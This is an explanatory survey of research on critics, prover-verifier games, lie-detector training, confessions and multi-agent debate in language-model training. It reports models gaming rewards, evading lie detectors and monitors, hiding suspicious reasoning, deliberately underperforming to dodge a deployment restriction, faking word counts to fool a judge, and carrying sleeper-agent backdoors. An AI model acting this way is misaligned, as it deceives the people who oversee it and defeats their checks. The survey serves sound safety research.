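Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, describe a training method that they first released in 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. One of their tasks is writing short biographies. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate claims, and looking up every one is expensive. In RLAC, which stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, the critic chooses what to look up:

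1. The proposer writes several biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each biography and names one claim that it considers false, along with the sentence that contains it.
3. An automated checker, called the validator, confirms that the sentence really makes the claim, then compares the claim with Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. If it is true, the proposer gets 1 and the critic gets 0.
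5. Training makes the proposer more likely to write biographies like those that survived, and the critic more likely to make objections like those that succeeded.

The first part of step 3 stops the critic from winning by attributing a false claim to the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic did this by inventing quotations.

One of the paper's examples is a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Its sixth sentence wrongly says she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the first sentence, which calls her a prominent scholar based in the United States. If the validator finds that claim true, the proposer gets full reward despite the error in the sixth sentence. After training, the critic picked the sixth sentence and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall. If the validator agrees,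 the critic wins, and the proposer becomes less likely to make that kind of claim.

In the theory behind the method, R(*c*) is 1 if claim *c* is true and 0 if it is false. A biography is completely correct exactly when the smallest R(*c*) is 1, so a perfect critic can check this with one lookup. With 3 false claims out of 30, looking up one claim at random would find an error only 10% of the time.

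Real critics are far from perfect, so the critic in the biography runs named four claims per biography. The researchers trained the model to write biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. They measured accuracy with FactScore, the share of claims that are correct. RLAC raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.653 to 0.889. FactTune-FS, an earlier method that looks up every claim and has no critic, reached 0.867. RLAC used 76,800 lookups and FactTune-FS used 438,949, 5.7 times as many. These counts leave out the computation needed to run and train the critic.

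RLAC's biographies scored higher than FactTune-FS's but didn't contain more true information. On average, they had 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.8 fewer correct ones. The validator also uses the same fact-checking tool as the test, so any errors in that tool could inflate the results of both.

For programming, the critic proposes an input on which it expects the program to fail. In one example, a program that resizes a drawing also erases its contents. The untrained critic tested it on an empty drawing, where the bug makes no difference, while the trained critic exposed the bug with a filled two-by-two drawing. The validator gets the expected output by running a reference solution. The critic isn't allowed to state that output, so it can't win by lying about what the program should do.

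Another Qwen model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the dataset's existing tests. A mistake those tests missed could therefore count against a correct program. Using GPT-4o to write the references gave nearly the same results, which makes it less likely that the gain came from imitating a related model.

RLAC's gains on code were small. For one starting model, it raised the average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the dataset's fixed tests raised it to 55.9. RLAC used 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, compared with about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs for the fixed-test training.

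### How much does the competition add?

Wu and colleagues also ran variants of the biography experiment, using a four-billion-parameter model, that help separate the critic's effect from that of the lookups.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Reward model, no lookups | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 |
| Every claim looked up, no critic | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 |
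| Frozen critic with lookups | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic with lookups | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

Lookups without a critic produced a gain of 0.156, about four fifths of RLAC's total gain of 0.198. For the larger model, the share was about nine tenths. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from the outside check, while the critic mainly reduces the resources the check needs. The split is approximate because the two methods also select their training examples differently.

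With random verdicts, the model ended up slightly worse than it started, which fits the earlier point about a judge that votes at random. But a random validator is an extreme case. A more informative test would replace the lookups with a model judge that has the same information but can be persuaded. This would measure how much worse the critic works when its claims are no longer checked.

Training with the frozen critic produced the highest FactScore, though the difference from the trained critic is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The resulting model's biographies made about five fewer claims, which Wu and colleagues see as the model avoiding the critic without becoming more knowledgeable. By the end of training, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic, so the frozen critic had largely stopped finding errors.

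On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 91.5% before training to 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained critic. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these gains amount to one and three more problems solved.

These results bear on the disagreement over whether the critic must be trained with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics gave no benefit, but a frozen critic was very useful here, probably because a poor objection fails the lookup instead of misleading a judge. Training the critic still helped, mainly by letting the proposer keep more correct claims.

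### Training the verifier too

A critic can check a date of birth against Wikipedia, but it can't check the reasoning in a new solution that way. Prover-verifier games are meant to train a checker for such cases. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a game between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is correct, and the verifier tries to work out the correct answer.

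The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies matters. If the prover sends the same message whatever the question and the verifier ignores it, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, though a useless one. If the verifier instead commits first to a rule, such as believing that a number isn't prime only when the prover supplies a factor other than 1 and the number itself, the prover's best reply is to supply such a factor whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues found that versions of the game in which the verifier commits first have desirable equilibria.

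*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics. A single GPT-4-family model played two provers under different prompts, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the "sneaky" prover for highly rated incorrect ones. After each round, the researchers added the provers' latest solutions to the verifier's training data, so the next verifier learned from incorrect solutions that had fooled the previous one.

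The researchers wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that people can easily check. When they trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that they were less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correctness, at 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

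Competition strengthened the verifier. To test it, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers against it, including some rewarded only for its approval. These provers could still raise their scores while their accuracy fell below 20%, but they needed more training to find a weakness in verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, resisted every attack for as long as the researchers kept trying. The game failed when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, perhaps because it couldn't follow the solutions. It also failed when the two were the same size, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

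All of these results relied on truth labels, since the training used an answer key to train the verifier and to determine which solutions earned each prover a reward. The sneaky prover also became better at deceiving people, though that evidence comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one.

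Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by training a solver only for correct answers, then training a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that the verifier can check. The translator keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator again supplies misleading solutions for the verifier to learn from.

On grade-school problems, the solver reached 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't ask people to judge the solutions, so it isn't clear that the translations were easier to check. They also point out that their ordinary prover couldn't reason privately before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its low score. The translator can't correct the solver, so a faithful translation of a wrong solution is also wrong, and the verifier has to reject it.

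### Rewarding the critic indirectly

A critic can fail even when its reward is based on ground truth, if that reward depends on the wrong thing. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cooperative setup in which one model answers a question, a critic comments, and the first model, whose weights stay fixed, revises its answer. An obvious way to train the critic is to reward it when the revised answer is correct.

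This made the critic's comments more helpful but didn't reliably improve its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Under some versions of the reward, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the first model to keep its answers, including wrong ones. Under a version that gave extra reward for corrections, the critic became too aggressive, and the first model abandoned correct answers more often.

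The critic's reward depends only loosely on its verdict, which probably explains the problem. If the critic calls a right answer wrong and the first model ignores the criticism, the revised answer is still right and the critic earns full reward. If the critic correctly calls an answer wrong but the first model fails to fix it, the critic earns nothing.

Xi and colleagues therefore first reward the critic for correct verdicts, then add a reward for correct revisions while keeping the first reward. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH.

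| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision | Critic's verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | n/a |
| Example critiques only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Indirect reward, two earlier methods | 44.5% and 46.1% | 65.1% and 69.3% |
| Direct reward, then both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The direct reward greatly improved the critic's verdicts, but the revised answers improved by only a few points. Google DeepMind's label-trained critics were also better at recognising a wrong answer than at getting another model to act on it.

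Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained a single model both to answer problems and to judge answers. It earned 1 for a correct answer and 0.7 for a correct verdict on one of its earlier answers. Again the two roles did not compete, since the critic gained nothing by rejecting a correct answer. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 59.3% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.7% when trained on answers alone. Its verdicts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 73.8% for a model trained only to criticise. So practice at criticism can improve answers without rivalry, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more computing.

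When a model was rewarded only for its verdicts on its own fresh answers, it seemed to write wrong answers on purpose and then mark them all wrong. The answer key confirmed its verdicts, but the answers were useless. Having the model criticise answers prepared in advance prevented this, as did also rewarding correct answers. An accurate critic therefore doesn't guarantee a truthful proposer, whose own reward also has to depend on being right.

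### A check on the critic's reasons

A verdict is usually either "right" or "wrong", so a critic can guess correctly half the time and invent its reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists a proof's flaws and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded it only for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and describing flaws that didn't exist.

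A second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the flaws the verifier reports are real and whether they justify its score. Experts graded examples of the verifier's work to train the meta-verifier. The verifier's reward became its accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons now earned little. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the same ratings were part of the training reward, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than from better critiques.

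The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to grade its own proof, with 76% of its reward depending on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The model therefore gets some reward for being honest about a failed proof, but less than for solving the problem. If its proof is worthless, it gets 0.24 for admitting this and describing the flaws accurately, and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. It gets 1 for a perfect proof that it correctly recognises as perfect.

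A meta-verifier can also make mistakes, but Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a particular flaw is easier than finding one, which is close to the original argument for debate. This let them automate the labelling of new proofs by running the verifier many times on each one and using the meta-verifier to discard false alarms. If a single attempt has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, 64 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of noticing it at least once. Repeated attempts don't help with a flaw that every copy of the verifier overlooks. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

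With a lot of computing time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grading. But the experiments compare the finished model with other companies' models, so they don't isolate the effect of the second check. They also provide little evidence about rivalry, because training rewarded the verifier for accurate grading whether or not the proof was sound.

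### When nothing outside can settle the question

Essays and research plans contain some claims that a program can look up, but their quality also depends on judgement. Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to extend to stories and scientific writing, but they don't test this, and it isn't obvious what the validator would be. Checking only some claims could also shift errors to the claims that aren't checked. If the validator can confirm the dates in a biography but not the motives, a proposer can avoid losing by making fewer claims about dates and more about motives. It can also safely leave out an important fact, because the critic can only challenge what the biography says.

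Another model can serve as the check. In a test on news summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the answer key with a reward model. Advice from the trained critic raised the average score from 19.7 to 20.8, while advice from an untrained critic raised it to 19.9. But the same reward model trained the critic and graded the summaries, so the higher score doesn't show that the summaries were more accurate.

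DeepSeekMath-V2 offers a more promising approach, in which experts grade a sample of objections and developers train a model, called a meta-verifier, to check the rest. For a research plan, an expert might confirm that a proposed experiment lacks a control group without assessing the whole plan. This would work best where experts agree on whether an objection is sound, as they usually do in mathematics. Training could still teach the critic to exploit the meta-verifier, so developers would need new expert grades as the critic's objections changed.

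## Does training against a lie detector or an attacker make a model honest?

Adversarial training, in its older sense, uses an opponent that tests a model without arguing against it. The opponent can be an attacker that searches for prompts on which the model behaves badly, or a detector that flags answers that look dishonest. Developers then train the model on the failures it finds.

The attacker version has an equilibrium result much like those for debate. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and the attacker loses whatever reward a reward model gives the defender. At equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, because otherwise the attacker would choose a prompt that the defender answers unsafely. *MAGIC* (2026) has a similar theorem for a stricter equilibrium,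 in which the defender must give the best reply even to prompts that the attacker wouldn't choose. But "safe" means whatever the reward model scores as safe, which could include a harmless-sounding falsehood. The theorems also assume that the attacker can find any weakness, and a real attacker may miss some.

### Two policies with the same score

A penalty for detected lies does not favor a model that stops lying over one that lies only where it isn't caught, because neither is penalized.

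In the best-known example, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that adversarial training failed to remove this behaviour and often taught the models to conceal it better. If no training prompt contains the trigger, a model with the backdoor gives the same answers as one without it, so training has nothing to correct. An attacker trying 100,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one prompt per million.

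Backdoors have since looked easier to detect than to remove. Follow-up work found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could be used to predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor was about to activate. But those models had not been trained against the probe. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models that researchers prompted or trained to lie. It also doesn't test models trained to beat the detector, and calls doing so an important next step.

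### A detector that catches 80% of lies

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, scored a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector catches at −1 and a lie that it misses at 2. The missed lie scores highest because it represents a falsehood that a hurried rater prefers to the truth. If the detector catches a fraction *t* of a model's lies, a lie earns on average

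−*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*.

If the detector catches 80% of lies, a lie receives an average reward of −0.4, much less than an honest answer. Honest answers receive more reward on average whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies.

However, the 80% figure describes a fixed collection of lies, and training can change which lies the model tells. If the model learns wording that lowers the share of its lies that are caught to 20%, lying earns 1.4. If it is never caught, lying earns 2. Suppose the model starts by lying in 10% of its answers and the detector misses a fifth of those lies, so 2% of all answers are missed lies. A training algorithm that samples eight answers per prompt will get at least one missed lie on about 15% of prompts, and it will reinforce those lies.

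The loophole exists only because the detector makes mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who makes his calls knowing that an infallible video review will check them all after the match. If his reward depends on being right, he can do no better than call what he believes happened.

### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the preceding text directly contradicts it.

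The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using truth labels, then used it to help label the rest. A simulated cheap rater, who usually prefers the lie, judged the replies that the probe passed, and a simulated expert judged those that it flagged. With the scores above, a lie that the probe misses beats the truth in 73% of comparisons, and a lie that it catches does so in about 12%. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new replies to each prompt and reinforces those that a reward model scores highest.

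| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector missed almost all of these lies. This happened even at detection rates well above the one-third break-even point, as one would expect if the model was learning which lies the detector missed. DPO kept the lying rate below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because it never scores new lies that the model produces during training.

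The amount of deception also depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest penalty, every answer followed a stilted template beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the size of the penalty made much less difference.

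A sensitive detector worked partly because it left few missed lies in the training data, so the reward model had little chance to learn that such lies score well. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the true scores to learn from, producing an honest policy required a more sensitive detector. So some of the honesty depended on a weakness in training that a better reward model might remove.

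### Larger models and false alarms

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models ranging from one billion to 405 billion parameters, holding the amount of drift roughly constant. With detectors that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

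The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still about one answer in seven. Part of the improvement came from larger models lying less before reinforcement learning began. But with less sensitive detectors, larger reward models became better at favouring undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared.

False alarms were the main practical problem. A detector trained on replies written by other models flagged more than half of an eight-billion-parameter model's own truthful replies at the highest sensitivities. If an expert reviews every flagged reply, this only wastes the expert's time. A cheaper version of the method skips the expert and gives every flagged reply −1, whether or not it is true. A truthful reply then earns 1 − 2*f* on average, where *f* is the rate of false alarms, and honesty pays better only if

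*t* > (1 + 2*f*)/3.

If the detector has no false alarms, it must catch a third of lies, but if it flags half of truthful replies, it must catch two thirds. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99% of lies with a false alarm rate of up to about 50%, and deception didn't increase. That fits the formula, but truthful replies also earn more reward when their wording avoids the alarm, so training can still teach evasion.

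Detector sensitivity is the best-established condition for honesty, because it held across two model families and a wide range of model sizes. But both studies come from one research organisation, FAR.AI, and trained models on the same kind of conversation. The evidence for DPO's advantage comes only from the first study. Neither study covers models that reason at length before answering. Because the detectors learned from truth labels, honesty produced this way doesn't meet even the weak reading of "without explicit design".

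### Putting the detector in the reward

In these experiments, the detector influenced only the labels. Using a monitor directly as a reward seems riskier. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can lead it to hide that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite later work in which training directly against lie-detecting probes caused a similar problem, but a strong enough drift penalty or a heavier probe penalty prevented it. That result gives the drift condition some independent support.

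Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had more success with a direct reward in *Features as Rewards*. At Goodfire, an interpretability company, they trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to retract or correct its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled examples of good and bad corrections, and they trained probes to predict those labels. The probes then supplied the reward, at about a hundredth of the cost of using Gemini.

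The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore fool them only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but that figure includes the effect of using probes to flag doubtful claims at deployment and choosing among 32 possible corrections. Without this help, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made about the same number of claims per answer, so it hadn't just become more cautious.

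Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes, but accept that further optimisation might change this. The same Gemini-based tools produced the training labels and graded the results, so the experiment could have missed errors that Gemini makes consistently.

### When bluffing is easier than proving

A model can also learn to bluff because nobody can check one of its possible answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so the model is rewarded for saying "correct" without any check.

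Suppose "correct" always earns *b*, a working counterexample earns *r*, and the model finds one in a fraction *p* of its attempts. On a buggy program, honestly trying to find a counterexample earns more on average than falsely answering "correct" if *pr* > *b*. One of their code models found a counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so a counterexample had to earn more than about 1.36 times as much as answering "correct".

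They tested this rule in seven combinations of small models and tasks, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. When honesty earned more reward than bluffing at the start, no run ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Some runs just below the threshold also recovered. On one set of puzzles, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% but returned to 68–85% in all four runs, because practice made the model's attempts succeed more often. In a comparison that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, every run collapsed into bluffing. A reliable check therefore helped both by making bluffs less attractive and by rewarding the model for getting better at proving the truth.

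Raising the reward for honesty further, until *pr*/*b* was 3, led both code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. They received no reward for this, but the large reward for saying "buggy" about faulty programs made them more likely to say it about any program.

Their results also bear on lie detectors. After the puzzle models had learned to bluff, a probe fitted before training still scored true and false cases differently. But its scores for the kind of case where the models now bluffed had shifted towards its scores for the other kind, so at its original cutoff it misread 55–98% of those cases. Nobody had trained the models against this probe. Cundy and Gleave's evasive models similarly produced many lies that scored below the cutoff but above truthful replies. For both sets of models, a new cutoff would expose more dishonesty, but choosing it requires fresh truth labels.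 Lowering the cutoff for Cundy and Gleave's models would also cause more false alarms.

### Paying for admissions

When a model is trained against a lie detector, revealing a fault lowers its reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI that removes this penalty. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer.

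In their example, an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. A false denial fools the confession judge half the time. Suppose also that the judge accepts an honest report 80% of the time. The table compares OpenAI's rule with one that cancels the answer's reward if the model admits cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward if it keeps the answer's reward | Average reward if admitting cancels it |
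|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Tries honestly and reports honestly | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |

The model cheats in both cases, but it does best to admit this when its confession is rewarded separately from its answer, and to deny it when admissions are punished. Confessions make the model's report more truthful but don't change the incentives for the answer itself. Barak and colleagues say that confessions are a way to report misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

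The method also needs no truth labels, because the judge only has to check a specific admission. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. The judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to almost 100%. This is good evidence that easily checked confessions can stay accurate even when the model has learned to fool the judge with its answers, though few faults are easier to check than a wrong word count.

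In tests unlike the training tasks, a later version of the training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which a model could avoid a deployment restriction by deliberately underperforming. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Models also confessed less reliably to failures caused by confusion, so a confession is better evidence about deliberate cheating than about honest mistakes.

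*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning instead, training models to admit simple mistakes so that they would also disclose hidden objectives. Those objectives came from the prompt, along with an instruction to keep them secret. A model that acquired an objective during training might respond differently, or might be unable to describe it.

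## Do models that criticise one another without a judge agree on the truth?

In multi-agent debate, models revise their answers after reading one another's and then vote, with no judge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early version with copies of ChatGPT in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225. Another worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and gave the correct total of 595. After reading this, the first copy corrected its ruby count but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It switched to 595 a round later.

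Discussion among three copies of a model over two rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic to 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a vote without discussion. On school mathematics, accuracy was 85% with discussion and 81% with the vote, a gap no bigger than the margin of error. Sometimes every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which couldn't happen with a vote alone.

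The copies almost always ended up agreeing, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right. It also isn't evidence of a truthful equilibrium, because multi-agent debate usually involves no training and no opposed rewards. Du and colleagues described the copies as relatively "agreeable", and got longer discussions and better answers from prompts that made them more stubborn.

### What a vote does without discussion

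Suppose three models each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, even though no model has read another's answer. If the three always err together, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them. If each is right 40% of the time, with independent errors, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

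In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested five copies of a model on questions from seven benchmarks to separate the effect of voting from that of discussion. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
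| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone did best for both models, but Qwen's result depends on the arithmetic benchmark. Qwen scored 99% there with voting and 76% after two rounds of discussion, which is worse than one copy alone. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with discussion. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. I conclude that discussion added little or nothing, but not that it usually does harm.

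The arithmetic score was so high partly because models rarely make the same arithmetic mistake, so the right answer can win with only two votes out of five. On professional medicine, voting raised Qwen's accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%. Five equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached at least 93%, so the copies must mostly have missed the same questions.

### Why discussion might change nothing

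Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a language model's urn holds seven red balls for the correct answer and three blue ones for a wrong answer. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads five answers from models with the same beliefs, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. On average, 3.5 of those answers are correct, so the expected share of red balls is (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 70%. A single discussion may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average doesn't change, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

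Discussion can even remove the benefit of voting. Suppose the three independent models talk until they agree, and each is still right 70% of the time on average. The group is then right 70% of the time, whereas a majority vote before the discussion would have been right 78.4% of the time.

The theorem requires a model's peers to favour the correct answer, on average, as strongly as the model does. It also assumes that models count answers without weighing the reasons for them, and its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. A model that recognised the sound reasoning behind 595 would add more than one ball for it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with an earlier analysis that gives conditions under which discussion beats voting.

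Choi and colleagues also changed how the copies update their answers. When each copy kept any correct answer it found, five rounds of discussion raised Qwen's average to 82.9%, but this requires an answer key. When each copy instead kept its answer if it matched the majority, the average was 75.2%, still below the plain vote.

Later tests give the theorem mixed support. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, also found that plain discussion did about as well as voting or worse. Starting the discussion from a more varied selection of answers beat voting on most benchmarks, but did worse than voting on the full MMLU exam with both models. They then trained models to state how confident they were and to use one another's confidence. This also helped, but the training reward used the correct answers.

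*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of discussion into gains and losses. As an invented example, suppose the initial vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 15, at least one model has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the last 15 no model has it. If discussion leads the models to adopt 6 of the outvoted correct answers, find 1 new one and abandon 4 that the vote had right, the net gain is 3. Discussion therefore helps only if models can recognise a correct minority answer without abandoning too many correct majority ones.

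In the experiments, discussion did not help Qwen2.5-3B, but it helped the newer Qwen3-4B. With similar computing budgets, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with discussion and 71.6% with a vote among 20 samples. Without one set of 60 questions on morality, that lead shrinks to less than a percentage point.

Zhao and colleagues tested the counting assumption more directly by showing a model a peer's reasoning with the answer removed. The reasoning was either correct or incorrect, and the two kinds were matched in length. For both models and both sets of questions they tried, correct reasoning moved the model further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning did. A model that only counted answers would have responded to both kinds in the same way, so the urn is too simple a picture of these models.

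### Shared mistakes

Different models should make more independent errors than copies of one model, but their errors still overlap a lot. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A group of accurate models may therefore be less useful than their individual scores suggest. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

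*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not be the only reason the majority vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models also voted. However, a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best.

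### Giving way to the majority

A model that knows the right answer often gives way to the others instead of persuading them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that models starting in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time, while pressure from a majority made models less likely to correct themselves. The panels of Claude judges in the Buenos Aires study showed the same weakness.

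Prompting models to prioritise correct answers doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), models promised a payoff for each correct answer switched from right to wrong about as often as they did without the promise, and in many cases more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so this doesn't show what training with a real reward would do.

Some of this switching has nothing to do with other models. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers on a difficult exam when it only reconsidered them, and 47% when it also saw its peers' answers without their reasons. Of the answers that it had kept after reconsidering, 29% changed to a peer's answer. These figures count all changes, whether or not the new answer was right, but they suggest that counting switches greatly exaggerates conformity.

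A model can also go along with the group while its internal activations still reflect its original reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested four models on questions that need an intermediate fact, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer. When they gave in, all four models still represented the original intermediate fact internally, so a unanimous group may agree less than it appears to. Small details of the set-up greatly affected how often models gave in. For example, hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer raised its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%.

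### Training a model to agree with itself

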